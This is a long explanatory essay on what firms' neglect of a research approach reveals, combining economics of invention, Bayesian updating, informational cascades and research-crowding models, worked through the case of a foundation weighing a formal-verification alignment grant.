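# When firms' neglect of a research approach is evidence against it

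## The dispute over what firms' neglect shows

Economists have argued since the late 1950s over what outsiders should conclude when companies that must make a profit neglect a line of research. The companies may be ignoring work that would fail, or good work that would not pay them enough if it succeeded. The answer matters to governments and charities, which can pay for research that companies will not do, and in artificial intelligence, where a few companies do much of the leading work.

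Suppose a charitable foundation receives a proposal for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The applicants want to use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that an AI system's behaviour stays within a written specification. Suppose also that no leading AI company is pursuing this approach. Should the foundation count that against the proposal or in its favour?

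A research approach is a distinct way of attacking a problem, such as formal verification or scaling language models (training larger ones on more data). An approach is neglected when those able to pursue it do little or no work on it. A company may neglect formal verification because its researchers examined and rejected it, or because nobody there ever looked at it.

### Three positions

The efficient-neglect reply is that firms ignore an approach because they judge it unpromising, so outsiders should not fund it. At its strongest it runs as follows. AI companies have the staff, the hardware and the unpublished results of earlier attempts. They also stand to gain, because customers want systems that do as they are told and an accident can ruin a company's name. If people with that much knowledge and that much to gain still leave formal verification alone, the likeliest reason is that they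 expect it to fail, and a foundation that knows less should not overrule them. One premise has long been respectable in economics: Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, stressed that perceived profit opportunities strongly motivate invention. (Perceived ones, note. An opportunity that nobody at the company has noticed motivates nobody.)

Proponents of the misaligned-incentives argument accept that companies respond to profit but deny that profit tracks value. A company weighs the private return, which is what it gains if the research succeeds, rather than the social return, which is what everyone together gains. When appropriability, the share of the social return that the discoverer can capture, is low, a company may pass over an approach it expects to work. Companies may also be racing, choosing research in order to make a discovery before their rivals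 without counting the loss this causes those rivals. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model (*On the Direction of Innovation*, 2021), inventors crowd into the most lucrative problems even when they receive the full social value of what they invent. Either mechanism would produce a market failure, in which firms following their own interest produce a worse allocation of research than was possible.

Other doubters accept all of that and still advise the foundation against funding the research. The foundation is a non-market funder, meaning a government body, charity or donor that pays for research without expecting profit. Such funders, they argue, lack the discipline of losing money on bad choices. Their staff have careers to protect and often know less than the companies do. They may also lack research taste, the ability to tell in advance which research will succeed and matter. Economists speak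 of government failure when poor information or incentives leave a public intervention doing no better than the market it was meant to correct. The same argument extends readily to private charity.

Someone can hold more than one of these views at once. A company might ignore formal verification for purely commercial reasons and happen to be right that it would not work.

### Promising, profitable and worth funding

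People who say that industry ignores an approach may mean that it is unlikely to work, or that it would work but be unprofitable. Both claims differ from saying that it is not worth funding at the margin, which means that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Much of the confusion comes from conflating these claims.

Suppose a verification project costs $10 million and success would bring a social return of $500 million from avoided accidents and cheaper testing. The company that did the work would sell a somewhat better product until its rivals copied the method, for a private return of $50 million. Appropriability, the private return as a share of the social return, is then one tenth.

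The company breaks even if the project has a 20 percent chance of success, since a fifth of $50 million is the $10 million it spends. Society breaks even at 2 percent. So if the company's researchers study the project carefully and turn it down on cost, the foundation learns that they put the chance below 20 percent, and that is all it learns. Anywhere between 2 and 20 percent the company is right to refuse and the project is still worth more than it costs. Raise appropriability to four fifths and the gap almost closes: the company now breaks even at 2.5 percent, and its refusal comes close to a judgement that the project is not worth its cost to anybody. (How far a refusal should move the foundation's own estimate is a matter for probability calculations.)

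The project could pass the 2 percent mark and still not be a good grant. The foundation might have a better use for the $10 million, and it has to find a team that can do the work. Even a project certain to succeed would be a poor use of its money if a company were about to pay for it anyway.

### Nelson and Arrow on underfunded research

The idea that private parties underpay for knowledge is far older than the economics of research. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, traces it to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science. Cato says that Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research in the Second World War, took his arguments from Bacon when he urged the federal government in 1945 to keep funding science in peacetime. It adds that Bush feared the break-up of the group of government-funded scientists he had recruited.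 That is a reason to examine his case more closely, though it does not make the case wrong.

Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) put the argument into economic form. A profit-seeking laboratory keeps adding basic research until the last dollar spent earns just a dollar back. Because others also benefit from the results, that last dollar returns more than a dollar to society. Nelson reasoned that if public laboratories can do the work at no greater cost, the mere fact that industry does some basic research is evidence that the country should spend more on it. He did not consider the argument conclusive, because basic research is not a uniform good and nobody can cleanly compare what it costs in public and private laboratories.

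Nelson's inference starts from research that companies do, and it is much less useful for research they avoid. If no company spends anything on formal verification, the first dollar may fall slightly or far short of paying for itself, and the foundation cannot learn which from the marginal argument.

Nelson returned to the subject decades later in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, where he still held that basic research makes possible an unpredictable but often large range of later inventions. He concluded that its results should generally be public. This unpredictability is a problem for both companies and foundations, because a funder who cannot foresee the uses of a result will also struggle to choose which results to pay for.

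Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the fuller theory. It treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a free-enterprise economy would invest less than the ideal amount in it: research is risky, those who fund it can capture only part of the value of its results, and information has increasing returns in use, because a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it.

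In Arrow's account of appropriability, information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined an inventor who finds, after elaborate tests, that some metal resists high heat. Every manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason should pay for the finding, as should any inventor it prompts to test related metals and anyone who benefits from what that second inventor finds. No workable patent law could collect all those payments. Basic research is the hardest to profit from, because its only output is an input to other people's research.

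Two other arguments in Arrow's chapter concern which research firms skip, not only how much they do. He compared the most an inventor could earn in royalties with the benefit to society. If an invention lowers production costs moderately, the inventor can collect the whole gain. If it lowers them drastically, the inventor's most profitable price is below the old price, so consumers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions. He also observed that researchers have little reason to prefer one approach to another early in a line of inquiry, and suggested starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. On that view, a company that rejects an approach early has little evidence for doing so, and would have better evidence later.

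Arrow concluded that optimal allocation would require the government, or some other agency not governed by profit and loss, to finance research. But he asked how such a body would decide how much to spend, and he thought choosing which contracts to award was a more serious problem than how to pay for them. He also reported his RAND colleague C. J. Hitch's view that government allocation is biased against risky projects and excessively centralised.

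In a comment printed after the chapter, Hitch describes how this goes wrong. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps had aircraft companies build prototypes at their own expense, flew them against one another, and gave the winner a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force was choosing among drawings and estimates. Companies tended to be optimistic at that stage, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. A foundation choosing among grant applications faces much the same problem.

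### Demsetz's reply

In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) used Arrow's chapter as his main example of a habit he criticized in economists generally, which he called the "nirvana approach". In a passage reprinted in the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he describes economists who look for a discrepancy between the ideal and the real, find one, and deduce that the real is inefficient. He wanted them to compare arrangements that could actually exist and choose the one likely to come closest to the ideal.

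He accused Arrow of three fallacies. One was to assume that the government would do better without checking whether it would. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a member of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, Peirce repeats the economist George Stigler's illustration of this mistake. The judge of a contest between two opera singers hears the first sing imperfectly and awards the prize to the second without hearing the second sing.

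Demsetz called another mistake the fallacy of the free lunch. Arrow had criticized markets for lacking contracts to shift every kind of risk. Demsetz replied that such contracts cost something to create and sell, and that if they cost more than they are worth, their absence wastes nothing. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account of Demsetz, calls their absence a market success, but Demsetz had only supposed that the costs exceeded the gains, not shown it.

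The last mistake Demsetz described was to reason as if people could be different. Insured people take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz treated this reduced care as a cost like any other, comparing it to the cost of mining iron ore. Some ore stays in the ground because it is too expensive to bring up, and nobody considers that inefficient.

Demsetz's ore comparison comes closest in the exchange to the efficient-neglect reply, although he was writing about insurance. It applies only partly to research. A mine owner can sell ore for what it is worth to the buyer, but a company that makes an approach work may collect only a tenth of its value, as in the verification example. In that case, the company's decision not to pursue the approach is much weaker evidence about whether anyone should. The comparison is fair where appropriability is high.

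Demsetz also began the comparison he asked for, writing that government employees are as averse to risk as everybody else and that governments are probably averse to political risks too. The Fraser Institute relays his example of politicians who left the postal service unimproved because improving it might mean layoffs and lost votes. He allowed that a government might be neutral toward risk, but wanted to see this demonstrated. In a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he says that a better arrangement than the market may well exist, but that Arrow's allegation of inefficiency was premature because Arrow had not demonstrated one.

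Each side needs evidence that the funder it favors, whether companies or foundations, chooses research well. Evidence that the other funds research badly is not enough. Arrow's conclusion was mostly about the total amount of research and the shortage of basic research. Firms could therefore be right to skip formal verification even if the economy spends far too little on research overall.

Later work offers some quantitative support for Arrow's side. In their review of the field, *Innovation*, Bryan and Williams (2021) hold that theory alone cannot determine whether free markets produce too little innovation or too much, since racing and taking customers from rivals push spending up while spillovers hold it down. They report an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that the social returns to research are at least twice the private returns. If a factor of two is read loosely as an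 appropriability of one half, the break-even point in the verification example would be 4 percent for the company and 2 percent for society. That window is narrow, but the estimate is an average over research that firms chose to do. For an approach they avoided, the gap between social and private returns could be much wider, or there could be none.

### What evidence could bear on the dispute

Using models of probability and of firms' behaviour, we can work out how much to infer from firms' neglect of an approach, given assumptions about how well informed the companies are, how much of the gain they keep, and how hard they race each other, but we cannot use the models to establish which assumptions hold for AI companies.

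Researchers can test some of those assumptions on drug companies, which leave long public records of what they tried. If the companies' choices change when the financial reward changes but the science doesn't, part of their neglect reflects expected profit rather than scientific promise. Whether that applies to AI depends on how similar the two industries are, and software has nothing quite like a drug patent.

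Measurements of what AI companies study can establish whether they neglect an approach. Counts of published papers miss research that companies keep private, and they don't show why companies neglect an approach.

The later fate of approaches that companies passed over is evidence of how good the companies' judgement is, but people remember the successes. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* lists several from before the computer age. Inventors who were outside the aircraft industry or weren't engine specialists developed the jet engine, and a young art historian invented the gyro-compass. These cases show that an industry's specialists can miss something large. But the list leaves out the ideas that specialists were right to ignore, so nobody can use it to calculate how often neglect was a mistake. Some of the outsiders in radio also founded firms to exploit their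 inventions, so the market didn't neglect those inventions even though established companies did.

Tests of funders' judgement compare reviewers' predictions with how the research turned out. The more accurate the predictions, the weaker the government-failure argument. But if reviewers predict badly and company researchers do no better, the efficient-neglect reply would also suffer, because a refusal by either group to back an approach would be little evidence against it.

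The record of public and philanthropic funding comes closest to the comparison Demsetz wanted, because it covers real funders with real staff and budgets. But it is hard to know what would have happened to the same research without their money.

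## How much neglect should lower one's estimate of an approach

A foundation that receives the formal verification proposal will have some estimate of its chance of success before considering what the companies are doing. Learning that no company pursues the approach should usually lower that estimate, by an amount that depends on why the companies stayed away. Under different but fairly plausible assumptions, an estimate of 20 percent can fall to about 1 percent or hardly change.

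### The Bayes factor

To keep the arithmetic simple, call an approach promising if a properly funded attempt would succeed, and unpromising if it would fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a neglected approach is promising equals the probability the foundation started with, times the chance of neglect if the approach is promising, divided by the overall chance of neglect. The same rule gives the probability that it is unpromising. Divide the first by the second and the overall chance of neglect cancels, which leaves:

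odds after learning of the neglect = odds before × (chance of neglect if promising ÷ chance of neglect if unpromising)

The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. If it is 1, the foundation learns nothing from the neglect, and if it is 0.1, the foundation's odds on the approach fall tenfold. A company's refusal is evidence against an approach only if the company turns down bad approaches more often than good ones. If it turns down nine in ten of both, its refusals carry no information.

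Suppose, purely for illustration, that the foundation's initial estimate is 20 percent (odds of 0.25), and that each of five companies would pursue a promising approach with probability 0.5 and an unpromising one with probability 0.1. If the companies judge independently, the chance that all five neglect the approach is 0.5^5, or about 0.031, if it is promising and 0.9^5, or about 0.59, if it is not. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.053, which lowers the odds to 0.013 and the foundation's estimate to about 1.3 percent. The verification project needed a 2 percent chance to be worth its cost to society, so the foundation should decline. Neglect by only four companies would leave the estimate at 2.3 percent, still above that threshold.

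Suppose instead that all five companies rely on the same judgement, perhaps that of one admired researcher. The foundation has then observed only one decision. The Bayes factor is 0.5 divided by 0.9, so the estimate falls to just 12 percent or so, six times what the project needs.

Or suppose the companies judge separately, but each has only a 0.3 probability of examining the approach. Each then pursues it with probability 0.15 if it is promising and 0.03 if it is not, and the estimate falls to about 11 percent. If instead every company examines the approach but low appropriability makes success unprofitable, a company might pursue a promising approach with probability 0.12, barely more often than an unpromising one. The estimate stays at about 18 percent.

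| Why no company pursues the approach | Chance of neglect if promising | Chance of neglect if unpromising | Bayes factor | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.053 | 1.3% |
| One judgement shared by all five | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Independent, each company examined it with probability 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Independent, but success would not pay | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 18% |

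These weaknesses compound. If success would not be profitable and each company had only a 0.3 probability of looking, the foundation's estimate ends at 19.5 percent, and asking what the companies were doing makes almost no difference to it.

The foundation will rarely know which row applies. Suppose it thinks the first two rows, five separate judgements and one shared judgement, are equally likely. It should average the probabilities of neglect in those two rows and then use that average to calculate its estimate, which is about 8 percent. This is closer to the 12 percent for one shared judgement than to the 1.3 percent for five separate ones, because companies that share a judgement are more likely to agree, so their agreement is evidence that they share one.

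The quality of companies' judgement matters as much as the number of companies judging. If a company pursues promising approaches with probability 0.9 and unpromising ones with probability 0.1, its neglect alone lowers the probability that an approach is promising from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. Defenders of the efficient-neglect reply can therefore accept that AI companies imitate one another but still argue that their shared judgement is very good.

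Neglect raises the estimate only if companies are more likely to ignore an approach if it would work than if it wouldn't, which is hard to believe of most approaches. Neglect can still count in a proposal's favour, because the foundation's money is less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

### Why companies' judgements go together

Companies hire from the same universities and from one another, and their researchers read the same papers. Even without these ties, companies could come to share a judgement by watching what the others do. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can happen among rational people with no desire to conform. An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen what others did finds it best to copy them, whatever his own information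 suggests.

As an example of the simplest version, suppose AI companies decide one after another whether to adopt formal verification, which is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each company has a private hint, known to be right three times in four, and sees earlier companies' decisions but not their hints.

The first company gets an unfavourable hint and rejects verification, and the second can infer that hint from the decision. If the second company's own hint is also unfavourable, it rejects verification too. If its hint is favourable, the two hints cancel out and it decides by tossing a coin. Suppose the second company rejects verification.

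The third company sees that the first two rejected verification. If verification would succeed, the first company had a 0.25 chance of an unfavourable hint. The second then had a 0.25 chance of an unfavourable hint and a 0.375 chance of a favourable hint followed by a coin toss that went against verification. The chance of two rejections is therefore 0.25 times 0.625, or 0.16. If verification would fail, the same steps give 0.66. The Bayes factor is 0.24, which lowers the third company's odds from even to 0.24. A favourable hint is three times as likely when the approach works, so if the third company receives one, its odds rise to 0.71, a probability of 42 percent. This is still below one half, so the company rejects verification despite its own evidence.

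The fourth company knows that the third would have rejected verification either way, so it learns nothing from that decision. It faces the same problem as the third and also rejects verification, as does every company after it.

An outsider who sees five rejections therefore has the same evidence as one who sees fifty, a likelihood ratio of 0.24. An outsider who starts from even odds should lower the estimate to 19 percent in either case. If each of the five companies had followed its own hint, the estimate would be 0.4 percent.

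Mistaken cascades are common in the model. When hints are right three times in four, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that late deciders end up in the right cascade 81 percent of the time. A decider who ignored everyone else would be right 75 percent of the time, so watching the others adds very little. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the thirty years of work that followed, compares this with a world where everyone can see everyone's hints and late deciders are almost always right. Cascades always provide less than half of that possible improvement over deciding alone, and about 23 percent of it with hints this accurate.

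Small differences in reputation make things worse. If the first company to decide is known to have slightly better information than the rest, the second company follows it, and so do the others, so every decision rests on a single hint. This is the shared-judgement row of the table, and it can happen without collusion.

In several of the survey's cases, people treat refusal as evidence. Patients turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did, and employers take a gap in a work history to mean that other employers said no. The 1992 paper used itself as an example. A referee who hears that two journals have rejected a manuscript will lean toward rejecting it. Since one acceptance would end the process, only rejections can cascade. Research approaches are a little like manuscripts in this respect, though many firms can adopt the same approach.

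The model fits AI companies only roughly. They publish some of their results, and staff who move between them bring some of the reasons for each company's decisions. Rivalry also discourages copying, because a company may do better on an approach that its competitors have left alone. The survey also explains that cascades depend on coarse choices. If companies could vary their spending finely and everyone could see it, each company's spending would reveal its hint and the others would go on learning. But spending cannot go below zero, so an outsider cannot distinguish a company that thinks verification almost worth trying from one that thinks it hopeless, since both spend nothing.

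Cascades are also easy to break. They rest on so little evidence that one public finding can make companies consult their own information again, even if the finding is weaker than a single company's hint. In the 1992 paper's simulations, where hints are again right three times in four, one public finding per thousand decisions raises the share of correct cascades from 81 to 86 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent. A foundation that suspects a cascade might therefore do better to pay for a small public test of verification than for the whole $10 million project. But a noisy finding released before any company has decided can do harm, because companies may follow it and stop revealing what they know.

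### If everyone took neglect as proof

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related difficulty in financial markets in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If share prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody who paid for research into a company could earn the money back. So nobody would pay for research, and prices could not reflect its findings. Prices must therefore stay somewhat wrong, by enough to reward the people who correct them.

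The same thing happens with neglected research. If every company took the others' neglect as proof that verification fails, none would spend money on checking. All five would neglect it whether or not it worked, so their neglect would not be evidence either way. In the worked example, neglect lowered the foundation's estimate from 20 percent to 11 percent, given a 0.3 probability of looking. With a probability of 0.1, the estimate would fall only to 17 percent, and with a probability of zero it would stay at 20 percent. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues report that people copy one another more in models where they must pay for their private hints.

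The efficient-neglect reply is therefore reliable only if enough people disregard it and check neglected approaches anyway. In a stock market, such people can earn trading profits, but those who check a neglected research approach make money only if its success would be profitable. Companies therefore have the least reason to examine the approaches that would bring them the least profit, so the last two rows of the table will often apply together.

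People who trust their own information too much can help others learn. In work by Bernardo and Welch that the survey describes, occasional overconfident entrepreneurs act on their own information when a more sober person would toss a coin or join the cascade, and everyone after them learns from their choices. An outsider who tries verification despite the companies' neglect may well lose the money, but if the attempt is public, others still find out what happened.

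### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about when an individual can expect to do better than established institutions. It starts from an economists' joke that a $20 bill on the ground cannot be real, because somebody would have picked it up. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) of it uses a bill that has lain in Grand Central Station for a week. Thousands of people have walked past it, so something must be wrong with it. The review adds that the same reasoning, pushed far enough, would prove that American health care is not overpriced, since otherwise some entrepreneur would have undercut it and grown rich.

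Yudkowsky's solution was to distinguish three properties. A market is efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict which way its prices will move on average. Shares in large companies are the standard example, because anyone who spots a pricing error can make money by correcting it.

In an inexploitable market, prices may be predictably wrong, but nobody can profit from knowing it. Housing is an example, because nobody can sell a particular house short. If a tenth of buyers expect a boom, they can bid prices up among themselves even while everyone else expects a crash. Only overpricing can persist this way, since anyone can buy an undervalued house.

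That asymmetry gives the efficient-neglect reply some support. Investors may go on pouring money into a fashionable approach for years, because doubters have no way to stop them. A neglected approach that would make its owner rich needs only one believer with money, so such approaches should be rare. (They should be less rare when testing the approach takes a data centre, because few believers have one.)

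A system is adequate if it achieves something people want at a given cost, such as saving lives at a certain price each. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a toy model of academic research. Researchers will take up any project that promises two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for anything that brings them enough prestige. A project that would give people a thousand years of healthy life per dollar but bring few citations and no prestige never gets done. Nobody in the model has missed a chance to get the citations or prestige they want, so the system is inexploitable in those terms, but it is badly inadequate at improving health.

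An AI industry could likewise leave no profits unexploited and still miss achievable improvements in safety. Its neglect of verification would then be good evidence that verification makes no money, but poor evidence about whether it works. In the toy model, one generous funder can fix the problem if only funders are at fault. But if researchers would also damage their careers by taking the money, the foundation may find nobody qualified to accept it.

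Yudkowsky's most concrete case is his wife's seasonal depression, which did not improve with the bright lamps that doctors recommend. He searched for studies of much stronger light and found none, but he still thought the idea worth trying. He put up about 130 bulbs at home, and she largely recovered. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence that the treatment works in general. But the test was cheap and the possible benefit large, so trying it made sense even at a low probability of success. The foundation can apply the same reasoning to small grants, though less easily to $10 million.

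Critics worry that all this encourages overconfidence. Slate Star Codex compares the book's advice to an investment guide, fit only for Warren Buffett, that tells readers to buy lots of stocks because they are great at it. The advice is fine for people with excellent judgement, but people without it also believe they have it. The reviewer's father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced that he should buy, and his family stopped him by reminding him that most buyers regret it. The foundation has the same problem with applicants. Nearly all of them can explain why bad incentives made the companies overlook their approach. They could do this whether or not the approach was any good, so the explanation alone should barely affect the estimate.

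Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*. He accepted that anyone who looks carelessly for broken institutions will find them everywhere. His first remedy was to check whether a cynical explanation's other consequences hold. For years, American hospitals gave babies who could not digest food an intravenous formula that damaged their livers. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy a safer formula from a hospital in Boston, which rules out the explanation that parents tolerated the harmful one because they did not care very much. The foundation could similarly check whether companies show more interest in verification where customers would pay for it, as they should if they neglect it because it is unprofitable.

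He also advised readers to side with existing experts rather than invent their own theories. He compared this to picking the winner of a fifty-kilometre race instead of running it. He thought that even someone who spent years trying should expect to improve substantially on what civilization knows between zero and two times in a lifetime. A foundation that chooses among specialists' proposals has the easier task, since it doesn't have to invent the theories itself.

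Finally, he told readers to bet and to learn from losing. After experiments had excluded 90 percent of the range of masses that the Higgs boson could have, he had staked $25 at even odds against the discovery of the particle, which physicists had predicted. He had calculated the odds in the same way as the foundation. He doubted that physicists could predict a new particle with odds better than nine to one. If the particle existed and was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, searching nine tenths of the range would miss it one time in ten. That is a Bayes factor of 0.1, which turns nine to one into roughly even odds. The particle turned up in the remaining tenth, and he concluded that he had trusted the physicists too little.

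This is sensible advice, but readers have to apply it to themselves, and those who most need it may do that badly. Slate Star Codex found the book's guidance on when to defer to others vague. In another review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Bayesian Investor was not persuaded that deference is generally harmful, but credited the book with clues to the areas where it is. Yudkowsky also had a stake in the question. In the same chapter he argues that MIRI can do better than universities on the problems it studies because its donors spare it the pressure to publish. That may explain why universities would neglect good work of this kind, but it does not show that MIRI's work is good.

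### When neglect is strong evidence

Neglect should count heavily against an approach when companies would very probably have pursued it if it were promising. This requires that they knew about it and examined it, ideally by trying it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60 percent of them were planting it, but two years later only 3 percent were. The villagers had eaten the corn and decided that it tasted worse, though a visitor in 1949 might have blamed ignorance or habit.

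The companies must also have expected to profit from success and had staff and money free to pursue it. Several should have reached their conclusions separately, or one should have an excellent record. Suppose the foundation learns from former employees that two companies independently examined verification with care and turned it down, at a time when their customers would have paid for it. If each would have pursued a promising approach with probability 0.9 and an unpromising one with probability 0.1, the estimated chance that verification is promising falls from 20 percent to 0.3 percent. Those two refusals are much stronger evidence than the unexplained absence of all five companies, and a few interviews might uncover them.

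The refusals should also be recent. Farmers in Iowa heard about hybrid corn nine years, on average, before they planted it. For most of that time, an observer could have pointed to experienced growers across the state who knew about the seed and didn't use it. Bikhchandani and colleagues think new evidence of the seed's value probably changed the farmers' minds, and in their model even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can end a cascade. A company that rejected verification when its AI systems were small and simple was judging a different problem from the one it has now, so the foundation should ask when the company last considered verification.

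## Economic models of why firms skip worthwhile research

If the foundation's interviews show that companies understand formal verification and still don't pursue it, the companies may be right about its prospects and yet wrong, from society's point of view, to skip it. Economists have built models in which every company knows each project's value and difficulty, so none neglects a project through ignorance or by copying others. Companies in these models still leave worthwhile research undone, sometimes even when a successful inventor collects the whole social value, so Arrow's point about low appropriability can't explain those cases. The models differ on which projects companies skip, which matters to the foundation because it has to decide about one project, not the market as a whole.

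### Crowding onto the best problem

The simplest case in Hopenhayn and Squintani has two researchers and two problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a better coding assistant is worth $1.6 million and formal verification $1 million, and that whoever solves a problem receives its full value. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Two researchers working on the same problem have a 75 percent chance between them, which is less than double because both may succeed and the second success adds nothing. Each is equally likely to receive the value.

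If both researchers work on coding, the expected value is 0.75 × $1.6 million, or $1.2 million. If they split up, it is half of $1.6 million plus half of $1 million, or $1.3 million, which is better for society. But a researcher who shares the coding problem expects $600,000, and one who moves to verification expects $500,000, so nobody works on verification.

The $600,000 overstates what the second researcher contributes. Her rival would have had an expected reward of $800,000 if he had worked on the coding problem alone. Her joining him raises their combined expected reward by only $400,000, and the other $200,000 of hers comes out of his. She would have added $500,000 by working on verification, without reducing anyone else's reward.

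Patents cannot fix this, because the researchers already receive the full social value of what they solve. A patent gives someone ownership of a solution, but Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute the trouble to nobody owning the problems. An owner of the coding problem would pay a second researcher at most the $400,000 she adds, and the owner of the verification problem could outbid him.

If the chances of success stay the same and only the value of the coding assistant varies, the researchers split up of their own accord when it is worth less than about $1.33 million. Above $2 million, both should work on coding, so the neglect of verification is justified. Between those figures, the neglect is a mistake. The foundation can therefore infer from the neglect that coding is worth at least a third more than verification, which is evidence about how the two rank. It can't infer whether verification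 deserves a researcher, because it would see the same neglect at $1.6 million, where verification does deserve one, and at $2.4 million, where it doesn't.

Whether the foundation should fund verification also depends on how large a grant it would take. To move one researcher from coding to verification, the foundation would have to cover the $100,000 difference in her expected reward, and the move would raise total value by $100,000. If coding were worth $1.4 million, a $25,000 grant would produce a gain of $150,000. If coding were worth $1.9 million, the foundation would pay over $210,000 for a gain of $25,000. A funder therefore gets the most value per dollar from problems that companies only just skip.

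Hopenhayn and Squintani also let problems differ in difficulty and cost. Researchers then crowd into the problems that offer the highest expected return for their time, which may be small, easy improvements. A very valuable problem can rank low if it is hard enough.

### Crowding over time

The case for spreading out is stronger because researchers who fail this year can try again next year. In the paper's two-period example, the problems are worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on a problem succeeds with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem succeed with probability 1/2. Over a single period, splitting up and crowding onto the more valuable problem both yield an expected 1.5. Over two periods, splitting up at the start yields about 2.55 and crowding yields 2.5, because the more valuable problem is more likely to remain available for the second attempt if the researchers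 split up first.

Competition again prevents this, because a researcher who moves to the lesser problem gives up 0.375 in the first period, and her half of the later gain is less than 0.03. Economists compare such outcomes with the choices of an imaginary planner who maximizes total value. The planner can leave a good problem for later because it will still be valuable next year, whereas a competing researcher who waits may find that someone else has already solved it.

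Hopenhayn and Squintani extend the model to many researchers and many problems, and two of the extensions have opposite implications for neglected research. In the first, the set of problems is fixed and researchers stay where they start. The market then leaves unstaffed some problems that the planner would staff. They calculate that the best allocation is worth up to about 20 percent more than the market's when a few problems are worth far more than the rest. Their formulas imply that in this worst case the planner would put people on nearly five times as many problems as the market does. Mistaken neglect would therefore be widespread, but correcting all of it would gain only about 20 percent, because the neglected problems are the least valuable ones.

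In the other extension, new problems keep arriving, and researchers incur a switching cost when someone solves the problem they are working on and they move to another. The losses are much larger. Using published estimates of patent values, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the market achieves about 28 percent of the possible value at the switching cost they assume, and about 17 percent as that cost approaches zero.

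None of the loss in those figures comes from skipped problems, so they don't support a neglected approach. In the long run of this version, the market and the planner work on the same range of problems and solve them at the same overall rate. The market wastes value because competitors crowd onto each good problem as it appears and then all have to pay to move to another. If nobody works on a problem in this version, the planner would not work on it either.

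### Whether AI companies crowd in this way

The model assumes a vast number of tiny competitors, but AI has a few large companies. A company that employed both researchers would split them up, because it would collect the whole $1.3 million. With several companies, most of the distortion remains, because when one of five equal companies adds people to a crowded problem, a fifth of the harm falls on its own staff and four fifths on its rivals. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention a related model by Moraga-González and colleagues in which a merger reduces overinvestment in the more profitable project but does not fix underinvestment in the more socially desirable one.

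Computing hardware is a bigger problem for the argument. A company can move it between projects far more easily than a drug company can retrain its chemists. In the model, crowding does no harm if moving is free and twice the effort solves a problem twice as fast. Everyone should then work on the best problem until someone solves it, and move to the next. Firms might therefore be neglecting verification only because a better problem is still unsolved.

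Secrecy makes that benign case less likely. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that competitors who hide their intermediate results often have to repeat the same steps, so twice the effort yields less than twice the speed. Companies also can't easily avoid a project that others have secretly begun. Gabrovski (2018), in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, bases a growth model on firms choosing among scarce research projects without coordinating.

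Secrecy about opportunities has the opposite effect. In the model, all companies can see the same open problems. If only one company knows about a promising problem, it can take its time because no competitor will start working on it.

Another assumption, that the winner takes everything, fails if rivals can copy a result within months. The discoverer then keeps only part of the value, and Arrow's argument applies again. This changes which problems companies choose if some results are easier to copy than others, but it need not if companies keep the same fraction of the value on every problem.

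Hopenhayn and Squintani's model also doesn't match the foundation's question because, as they note in the published article, they study separate problems rather than rival approaches to the same one. Verification competes with other ways of making AI systems reliable and would lose some of its value if one of them succeeded.

### Racing to easy projects

A different line of work centers on projects that partly replace one another. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) describe companies that race to make easy, less valuable discoveries and also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

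In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) illustrate the race with a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half as much, because vaccinated people need less treatment and people who can be treated have less need for a vaccine. The total is 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the treatment does. Inventors again collect the full value of what they invent.

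To see when companies get the order wrong, suppose that a treatment takes half as long to find, that nobody minds waiting, and that once one project is finished, all companies move to the other. If two companies are working on the vaccine, each expects 6.5, half of the total. A company that switched to the treatment would expect about 6.2, so both stay with the vaccine.

With five companies, each expects 2.6 from staying with the vaccine and about 2.7 from switching to the treatment. The treatment is now the better choice whatever the others do, so all five choose it. The total falls to 11, and each company expects 2.2. All five would be better off if they could agree to start with the vaccine.

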